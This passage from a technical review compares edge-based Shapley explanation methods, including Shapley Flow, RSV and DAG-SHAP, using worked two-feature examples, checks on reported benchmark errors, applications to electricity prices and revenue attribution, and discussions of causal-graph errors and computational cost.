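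| Method | Score of (X1, X2) | Error against split-node ASV | Error against equal treatment of X1 and N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent SHAP | (1.5, 4.5) | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| ASV | (2, 4) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley value | (2.5, 3.5) | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| DAG-SHAP | (2.67, 3.33) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Shapley Flow, credit to X1 and N2 | (3, 3) | 0.33 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues compared one edge-based method with four feature-based ones. They left out Shapley Flow and RSV, so their experiments don't show how the edge-based methods differ from each other on real data.

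### Are the reported errors plausible?

The synthetic data come from a known formula, so we can work out how far exact scores would be from the benchmark if the model had learned the formula perfectly:

| Method | Exact scores | Reported, network | Reported, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 0 | 6.84 | 4.21 |
| ASV | about 1.6 | 78.92 | 94.09 |
| Causal Shapley value | about 11 | 58.75 | 33.98 |
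| Independent SHAP | about 21 | 19.80 | 21.30 |

The reported errors are close to the exact value for independent SHAP but around 50 times too large for ASV. X3 illustrates why the exact ASV error is small. ASV always adds X3 after X1, so its score is X1·(N3 − 5), where 5 is the average of N3. In DAG-SHAP, the edge from X3 comes after the direct edge from X1 in three quarters of the orders. In the rest, the model still uses the average of X1, which is also 5. The two scores differ by (X1 − 5)·(N3 − 5)/4, or about 1.6 on average. The differences for the other features have the same average size.

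The reported ASV scores have an error of 78.92 against the benchmark, about twice the error of about 38 that would result from giving every feature a score of zero. Chance variation between samples doesn't explain this, since subtracting it lowers ASV's error only to 75.99. The fitted distributions or the code are more likely causes. Sun and colleagues also report that ASV fails to give X1 and X2 a wider range of scores than X3 and X4, but exact ASV scores do have a wider range for X1 and X2.

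The definitions of ASV and DAG-SHAP lead to nearly the same explanation for this data set, so DAG-SHAP's large advantage over ASV isn't evidence that its definition is better. DAG-SHAP's advantage over independent SHAP does reflect a difference between the definitions, because independent SHAP gives X1 and X2 no credit for their effects on X3 and X4. We can't repeat this check for the census and wage data because nobody knows the true equations.

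### Electricity prices in France

*Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (Schreyer, Tausendfreund and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed use of edge scores outside the papers that introduced the methods. It applies Shapley Flow to electricity prices in France and Spain between 2018 and 2023. The graph runs from the calendar and the weather, through demand and power generation, to the price. Boosted trees model every node that has parents, and the paper explains 1,000 data points against 96 background points.

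The analysis needed a causal graph because simple correlations were misleading. French electricity prices tend to be higher when more nuclear power is available, which seems to contradict the law of supply. This happens because operators schedule maintenance for the summer, when demand and prices are low. Among hours with similar demand, prices tend to be lower when more nuclear power is available.

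In Shapley Flow, the gas price had the strongest direct effect on the French electricity price, followed by demand and nuclear availability. The indirect routes were more informative:

- Warmer air lowers the price by reducing the demand for electric heating, but only up to about 10 °C. Above 20 °C, further warming raises the price, probably because people use air conditioning.
- Low river flow raises the price by reducing hydropower, mainly below 500 cubic metres per second.
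- Very low river flow also raises the price by leaving nuclear plants short of cooling water. This happens rarely, but the effect can be as large as the one through hydropower.

Edge scores measure the last two routes separately, whereas a single feature score for river flow would merge them. The distinction matters to an energy planner, who would respond differently to each route.

The evidence that the scores are correct is weaker. Schreyer and colleagues found that the scores agreed with a separate linear causal model and with what experts know about power plants, but they didn't compare them numerically with SHAP or any other attribution method. They also note that the fitted models predict some intermediate variables much less accurately than the price, and consider this unimportant because they focus on the final outcome. It does matter for the indirect routes, because the score of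 the route from river flow through nuclear power depends on how well the model predicts nuclear availability from river flow.

Schreyer and colleagues answered what-if questions by changing the inputs of the price model and computing new predictions, without using the edge scores. With 10 gigawatts more nuclear power throughout 2022, the average predicted price in France falls from €278 to €247 per megawatt-hour. For Spain, they estimated that a cap on gas prices lowered the electricity price by €71, close to the €68 that other researchers had found with a detailed market model. This agreement supports the price model but doesn't test Shapley Flow.

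### Root causes of changes in revenue

Companies face a similar problem when revenue falls and they want to know which part of the business caused it. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that covers more than 130 business measures. It uses causal links but gives the credit to nodes rather than edges. It is still relevant because it tests the same choice between fixed and averaged orders.

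The usual business method splits a change in revenue between price and units sold, and ignores the effect of price on sales. A causal alternative fits a model for each node in a graph and uses the Shapley formula to divide the change among the nodes. When Zhou and colleagues applied both to the revenue of two vendors, the results differed considerably, and there was no way to tell from the data which was right.

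They therefore ran four simulations in which price affects units sold, repeating each 100 times with 100 observations before the change and 100 after it. When only the price changed, the business method wrongly attributed change to units sold, while the Shapley method and their own new method were both close to the truth. When price and sales behaviour both changed, the new method was closer to the truth than the Shapley method.

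The first result is strong evidence for including causal links, because there is only one cause to find. The second depends on how we define the true contribution. Zhou and colleagues define the contribution of units sold as its effect after the price has changed, and their method uses this order. The Shapley method averages over both orders, so it must give a different answer. Customers can start buying less at any given price before the company changes its price, just as N2 can change before X1 in the two-feature example, although Zhou and colleagues consider this order causally impossible.

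In the simulations, the Shapley method failed when the graph had wrong or missing edges, and it was unreliable with only 30 observations even when the graph was correct. Shapley Flow and DAG-SHAP may have the same problems, since both need fitted relationships between features.

### Medicine and user studies

Medicine was the main example in the original work on Shapley Flow, but a medical study can also use a causal graph and SHAP scores without combining them. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (2026) explains a model that predicts how patients recover from a type of brain haemorrhage. It ranks the features by ordinary SHAP scores and separately draws a graph of possible causal pathways. It warns that SHAP measures importance within the model and doesn't establish causes. Edge scores would connect the ranking to the graph, but they would also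 make the explanation depend on pathways that the study treats as hypotheses.

In fairness research, the RSV analysis of an income gap used invented equations. No independent study seems to have compared Shapley Flow, RSV and DAG-SHAP on the same data.

No published study appears to have tested whether people understand edge scores better than feature scores. Wang and colleagues argue that edge scores give a fuller picture and help users reason about broken links, but they base this on their own reading of examples. They show only the ten largest edges for each person in the survey, which suggests the full graph would be hard to read. Schreyer and colleagues likewise show only the 25 most important edges.

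A useful experiment would give people either feature scores or edge scores and ask them to predict how the output changes when an edge is removed. People given edge scores might not do better, because an edge's score can differ from the fall in output that removing it causes, as it does for both of X1's edges in the two-feature example.

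## What does an edge-based explanation need in knowledge and computing?

The two-feature example supplies everything the edge-based methods need. We know that X1 causes X2, that X2 = X1 + N2, and that N2 goes from 0 to 2. With real data, only the prediction model is available to run, and someone has to supply the rest:

| Method | Graph | For each feature with parents | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Flow | complete | a function | a value in the background and one in the foreground |
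| RSV | complete | a function | a distribution to average over |
| DAG-SHAP | complete | a distribution given its parents | not needed |

### Can data reveal the noise?

Wang and colleagues set the noise of a continuous feature to its prediction error, and the noise of a categorical feature to a random draw between 0 and 1 that fits the observed category. Both rules make an assumption about how noise and parents combine, which data can't confirm.

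To see why, suppose that X1 is either 0 or 1 and that N2 is uniform between 0 and 2. Then X2 is uniform between 0 and 2 when X1 = 0, and between 1 and 3 when X1 = 1. A different equation produces exactly the same data: X2 = N2 when X1 = 0, but X2 = 3 − N2 when X1 = 1. N2 could be a trait that raises X2 in untreated patients and lowers it in treated ones. Under this equation, N2 is 0 in the background and also 0 in the foreground, where X2 = 3. The noise doesn't change, so X1 gets all the credit:

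| Edge | Shapley Flow if X2 = X1 + N2 | Shapley Flow if treatment reverses the noise |
|---|---|---|
| X1 → f | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X1 → X2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| N2 → X2 | 3 | 0 |
| X2 → f | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If X1 had stayed at 0 in this case, X2 would have been 2 under the first equation and 0 under the second. Nobody can observe the same case with both values of X1, so more data wouldn't help us choose between the equations. Even an experiment that assigned X1 at random would give the same results under both.

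Categorical features have the same problem. Suppose a yes-or-no feature has a 30% chance of being "no" when X1 = 1 and a 50% chance when X1 = 0. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, observing "no" with X1 = 1 means the noise is below 0.3, so the feature would certainly still be "no" with X1 = 0, because 0.3 is below 0.5. But if the noise were drawn separately for each value of X1, the feature would be "no" only half the time. Wang and colleagues average over several noise values, which accounts for uncertainty about where in the interval the noise lies, but not for the possibility that the rule is wrong.

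DAG-SHAP avoids this problem because it needs only the distribution of each feature after interventions on the edges into it, so it would give the same scores under both equations above. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues estimated these distributions with a mixture density network, a neural network that outputs a distribution instead of a single prediction.

The tradeoff is that DAG-SHAP can't show how X1 affected X2 in this particular case. It uses the average effect of changing X1 from 0 to 1, which is a rise of 1 in X2 under either equation. If the second equation is true, X1 caused the entire rise of 3 in this case, but DAG-SHAP can't show that. The difference may matter to someone explaining a single patient's result, but only a scientific argument for one of the equations would justify the more specific answer.

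### What happens if the graph is wrong?

An analyst could leave out the edge X1 → X2, or draw it backwards. Suppose X1 and N2 are normally distributed in the population with equal variance. If the analyst believes that X2 causes X1, the best-fitting equation is X1 = X2/2 + N1, apart from a constant. This equation describes the data exactly as well as the correct one. In the example, X2/2 rises to 1.5 but X1 only to 1, so N1 must fall from 0 to −0.5.

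The table shows the recalculated scores. The credit that "starts at" a feature is the feature's own credit if the feature is a source, and its noise node's credit otherwise.

| Graph | X1 → f | X2 → f | Starts at X1 | Starts at X2 | DAG-SHAP (X1, X2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 | (2.67, 3.33) |
| No edge between features | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | (1.5, 4.5) |
| Edge reversed | 1.5 | 4.5 | −0.75 | 6.75 | (−1, 7) |

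The first four columns of scores come from Shapley Flow, and RSV gives the same numbers. With the reversed edge, both Shapley Flow and DAG-SHAP give X1 a negative score, although raising X1 never lowers the output in this example. The wrong equation predicts X1 = 1.5, and the methods treat the shortfall of 0.5 as X1's own contribution.

The scores for each method add up to 6 in every row, so checking the totals wouldn't reveal the mistake. The edges into the model keep their scores only because f is linear in each input.

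### Hidden common causes and cycles

All three methods assume that the noise terms of different features are independent, which fails if two features share a cause that isn't in the graph. Suppose health-conscious people exercise more and eat better, but exercise has no effect on diet. If nobody measured health-consciousness, a fitted model will still predict diet from exercise. If an analyst has drawn an edge from exercise to diet, that edge will receive credit for an influence that doesn't exist. With the numbers from the two-feature example, Shapley Flow would give it 1.5 units.

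Researchers have studied this problem more thoroughly for do-Shapley values, which intervene on whole features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* allows hidden common causes as long as the data and graph determine the effect of setting each coalition of features. In a simulation where two variables had a hidden common cause, its fitted causal models could still estimate the do-Shapley values.

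The condition has since become easier to check. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is enough to identify the effect of setting each feature on its own. For 20 features, this means checking 20 effects instead of about a million coalitions. The theorem doesn't cover edge interventions, in which a feature sends one value to the model and a different value to another feature.

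None of the three methods works on a graph with cycles. For example, high blood pressure leads a doctor to prescribe a drug, and the drug lowers blood pressure. A depth-first search would follow this loop forever, and DAG-SHAP would have no valid edge order because each edge would have to come before the other. The usual remedy is to give each variable a separate node for each point in time, so that today's blood pressure affects tomorrow's prescription. This requires data over time and makes the graph much larger. Sun and colleagues name time-dependent settings as future work.

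### Can an algorithm find the graph?

Frye and colleagues warned in 2019 that methods for discovering causal graphs vary widely in performance, and that people very rarely know the full causal model behind a data set with hundreds or thousands of features. Partly for this reason, they designed ASV to work with a partial causal order. The edge-based methods need a fuller causal graph, with every edge between the features.

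The PC algorithm, which Ng and colleagues use for Causal SHAP, often can't determine the direction of some edges. With only X1 and X2, it would find that they are statistically dependent, but not which causes the other. Ng and colleagues therefore estimate the effects in each possible graph and average them. X1 has an effect of 1 on X2 if the edge points from X1 to X2 and no effect if it points the other way, so the average of 0.5 is wrong in both cases.

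A better approach would be to calculate the edge scores separately for each graph that fits the data and report the range. The credit that starts at X1 would range from −0.75 to 3, so the user would see that the data can't determine even its sign, which a single average would hide.

Even with a correct graph, the fitted functions may be inaccurate. If each node has its own model, an error in predicting one feature carries over to every feature downstream. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations* describes this risk and notes that some methods reduce it by modelling all the variables together.

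### Do feature-based methods assume a graph too?

Wang and colleagues answer the objection that few people have a complete causal graph by arguing that existing methods already make causal assumptions and that Shapley Flow just makes them explicit. Independent SHAP, for example, corresponds to a flat graph in which no feature affects another, and that graph is wrong for most real data.

The reply holds against someone who reads independent SHAP scores as the effects of changing real features. But the flat graph is correct for someone who only wants to know how the program uses its inputs, since the numbers entered into a program don't affect each other.

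Even for real features, explicit assumptions can be wrong. In the two-feature example, the credit that starts at X1 should be 3. The flat graph gives 1.5, and the reversed graph gives −0.75, which is further off. A user who is fairly sure of the main causal directions will probably do better with a detailed graph. If the directions are guesses, the flat graph may be safer, because its main fault, leaving out the effects of features on each other, is easy to state.

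### How many orders are there?

Shapley Flow averages over depth-first runs, and each time a run reaches a node, it can take the node's outgoing edges in any order. If R(j) is the number of ways to explore everything below node j, and j has k children, then

R(j) = k! · (the product of R over the children of j)

with R = 1 for the output. In the two-feature example, R(X1) = 2 and R(N2) = 1, so the added source has 2 · 2 · 1 = 4 runs.

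The number of possible orders grows quickly when nodes branch. Suppose nine features form three layers of three, each node has an edge to every node in the next layer, and the last layer leads to the output. This graph has about 13 billion orders, compared with 362,880 for nine features in a flat graph. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled 10,000 orders. If the model and all the equations are linear, the order makes no difference, so a single order gives the exact scores.

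Sampling reduces the number of runs but doesn't shorten them, because each run follows every path from a source to the output. If 20 features each have a noise node, and each feature affects all the later ones and the output, there are 1,048,575 paths. DAG-SHAP changes each edge only once per order, so it would need 210 steps in the same graph, although each step may involve simulating many features.

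RSV has a similar problem. Singal and Michailidis show that an exact calculation can take time that grows exponentially with the number of edges, which can itself grow with the square of the number of nodes. For linear models, the time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. In other cases, they sample sets of sister edges, the edges that branch off the path they are scoring. If S is the number of samples, the probability of an error of at least t is at most

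2·exp(−β·S·t²)

where β is a positive constant that depends on the edge and the model. Singal and Michailidis don't give a general value for β, so the formula doesn't tell a user how many samples to take. Their test on three layers of three nodes gives some idea. For an edge with an exact score of 1/3, the standard deviation of the estimate was about 0.06 with 100 samples and 0.02 with 900.

With three layers of seven nodes, estimating one edge's Shapley value took about 10 seconds for 100 samples and 90 seconds for 900. With five layers of seven nodes, 900 samples took about seven hours. The increase comes mainly from the number of paths to the edge, which rises from 49 to 2,401, because each sample requires a calculation for every path. Singal and Michailidis suggest sampling the paths as well and running the calculations in parallel.

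### How many orders does DAG-SHAP need?

Sun and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants. Let m be the number of edges, τ the number of valid orders sampled, and r the largest range of the contributions that a single edge can make in different orders. The probability that a feature's estimated score is off by at least ε is then at most

2m·exp(−2τε²/(m²r²))

Their synthetic data set has 8 edges. If r = 1 and we want at most a 5% chance of an error of 0.1 or more, we need

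τ = (64 / 0.02) · ln(16 / 0.05) ≈ 18,500

orders for each prediction, far more than the 200 that Sun and colleagues used in their main experiments. With 200 edges, the same calculation gives about 18 million.

The bound is looser than necessary because it allows for an error on every edge in the graph, while a feature's score adds up only the edges that leave that feature. In the synthetic graph, X1 has three outgoing edges, and with m = 3 the same argument gives about 2,200 orders. This number would stay the same in a larger graph if X1 still had three outgoing edges and r didn't change. For a single edge, about 185 orders are enough. These figures cover only the error from sampling orders, and sampling more of them doesn't correct a badly fitted distribution.

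The orders also have to be valid, meaning that every edge into a feature comes before any edge out of it. The algorithm printed in the paper finds valid orders inefficiently, by shuffling all the edges and discarding the result if it breaks this rule. In the 8-edge graph, X3 and X4 each have two incoming edges and one outgoing edge. For each feature, the outgoing edge comes last of the three with probability 1/3, so one random order in nine is valid.

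Sun and colleagues also tested a graph with 100 features and 200 edges, made of 25 copies of the smaller one. Only one in 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) random orders is valid for this graph, so the code they timed must have found valid orders in some other way. Building each order step by step would change the scores, as it did in the two-feature example. An easy solution for this particular graph is to start with a random order and swap any outgoing edge that comes too early with the later of its feature's two incoming edges.

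The test used a server with 512 logical processors. With 128 orders spread over 128 threads, the calculation took 57.5 seconds, or about two hours of single-thread work. Two independent sets of 128 orders gave scores that differed by 5.17% on average. With 384 orders, the difference was 3.71%. Sampling error normally falls with the square root of the sample size, which would have reduced the difference to about 3%.

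### Would the do-Shapley speed-ups help?

Recent work on do-Shapley values saves time by recognising coalitions that must have the same worth. In a chain A → B → Y, A affects Y only through B, so setting A makes no difference once B is set. The coalitions {A, B} and {B} therefore need only one calculation between them. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations* reduces each coalition to the features that still matter and stores the result for reuse. In random graphs where each possible edge was present with a probability of 0.1, this avoided about 90% of the calculations for larger numbers of features. The gain was smaller in a test with 100 features and 1,000 orders, where the running time fell from 26 to 21 minutes.

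Witter and colleagues use the same reduction to calculate the scores exactly, in time proportional to the number of reduced coalitions. A chain of 20 features has more than a million coalitions but only 21 reduced ones, including the empty one. If there are too many reduced coalitions to calculate, their estimator can stop early. When it has covered most of them, it can be several orders of magnitude more accurate than earlier estimators.

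Neither method saves anything if every feature has a direct edge to the output, because no feature can then block another completely. Such graphs are common when people explain a model, since the model usually takes all the features as inputs. In Wang and colleagues' census graph, for example, every feature has an edge to the model.

Neither paper applies the idea to edges, but we can work out where it would help. In RSV, an active edge matters only if it lies on a path of active edges from the added source to the output. The two-feature example has six edges, including the two from the added source, which gives 64 sets of active edges. These sets produce only eight different combinations of active complete paths, so eight calculations are enough. Unlike the do-Shapley version, this works even though both features feed the model directly.

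The same trick would not help DAG-SHAP, which always changes the edges into a feature before the edges out of it. If we remove the edges that no longer matter from a set of interventions, we can recover the full set by adding back the edges that had to come first, so two different sets never reduce to the same one. In Shapley Flow, a program could reuse a result whenever two histories leave the same values in all the nodes' memory slots, but it would still have to follow every path.

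### Can people read the result?

A graph of 12 features in which each affects all the later ones has 78 edges, not counting those from noise nodes. Wang and colleagues show only the ten largest, which makes the graph readable. However, the visible scores then no longer balance at each node, and many small edges that add up to a large effect can be hidden.

Choosing the largest edges also favours those near the output, where credit from several causes combines. In the two-feature example, the two largest edges are N2 → X2, with 3 units, and X2 → f, with 4.5. Showing only these would leave out X1, although half of the change starts there.

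It would help to combine each node's smaller edges into a single "other" edge, so that the totals still balance. Boundary consistency also lets Shapley Flow users start with a coarse graph and add detail later without changing the scores already shown. A doctor could first see how much of a risk score comes from age, sex and race, then add detail only to the part of the graph that seems surprising.

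### The graph inside a neural network

A neural network is itself a directed graph, in which units pass numbers to other units. Scoring its edges would avoid many of the difficulties above, because we know every edge and function inside a trained network. An ordinary network without random steps also has no noise to infer and no hidden common cause.

The amount of computation is a much greater obstacle. A small network with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 21,100 edges but 10 million paths, and each run of Shapley Flow would have to follow all of them. Wang and colleagues, Singal and Michailidis, and Sun and colleagues apply their methods to relationships between variables, not to the inside of a trained network.

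Researchers who study networks commonly score edges with gradients instead. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the value on an edge changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every edge. Multiplying it by the actual change in the value gives a score. In the two-feature example, the result depends on where we measure the gradient:

| Edge | Gradient at background | Gradient at foreground | Average | Shapley Flow |
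|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → f | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X1 → X2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| N2 → X2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| X2 → f | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The two edges into f should account for a change of 6, but their scores add up to 3 at the background and 9 at the foreground. Averaging each edge's two scores happens to match Shapley Flow here because the output is a quadratic function of the sources. With f = X1·X2², the averages for these two edges would add up to 13.5, although the output rises by 9. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the straight line from background to foreground, gives 3 to X1 and 6 to X2, which add up to 9. Shapley Flow splits the same total into 3.5 and 5.5.

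Wang and colleagues object that two earlier methods for assigning credit inside networks, Conductance and DeepLIFT, implicitly assume linearity and continuity. They wanted a method that also works for discrete features and for models without gradients, such as decision trees. The objection matters less inside most neural networks, where values are continuous and gradients are available. If a network is small enough to sample, Shapley Flow could still show how much the gradient scores miss when units interact.
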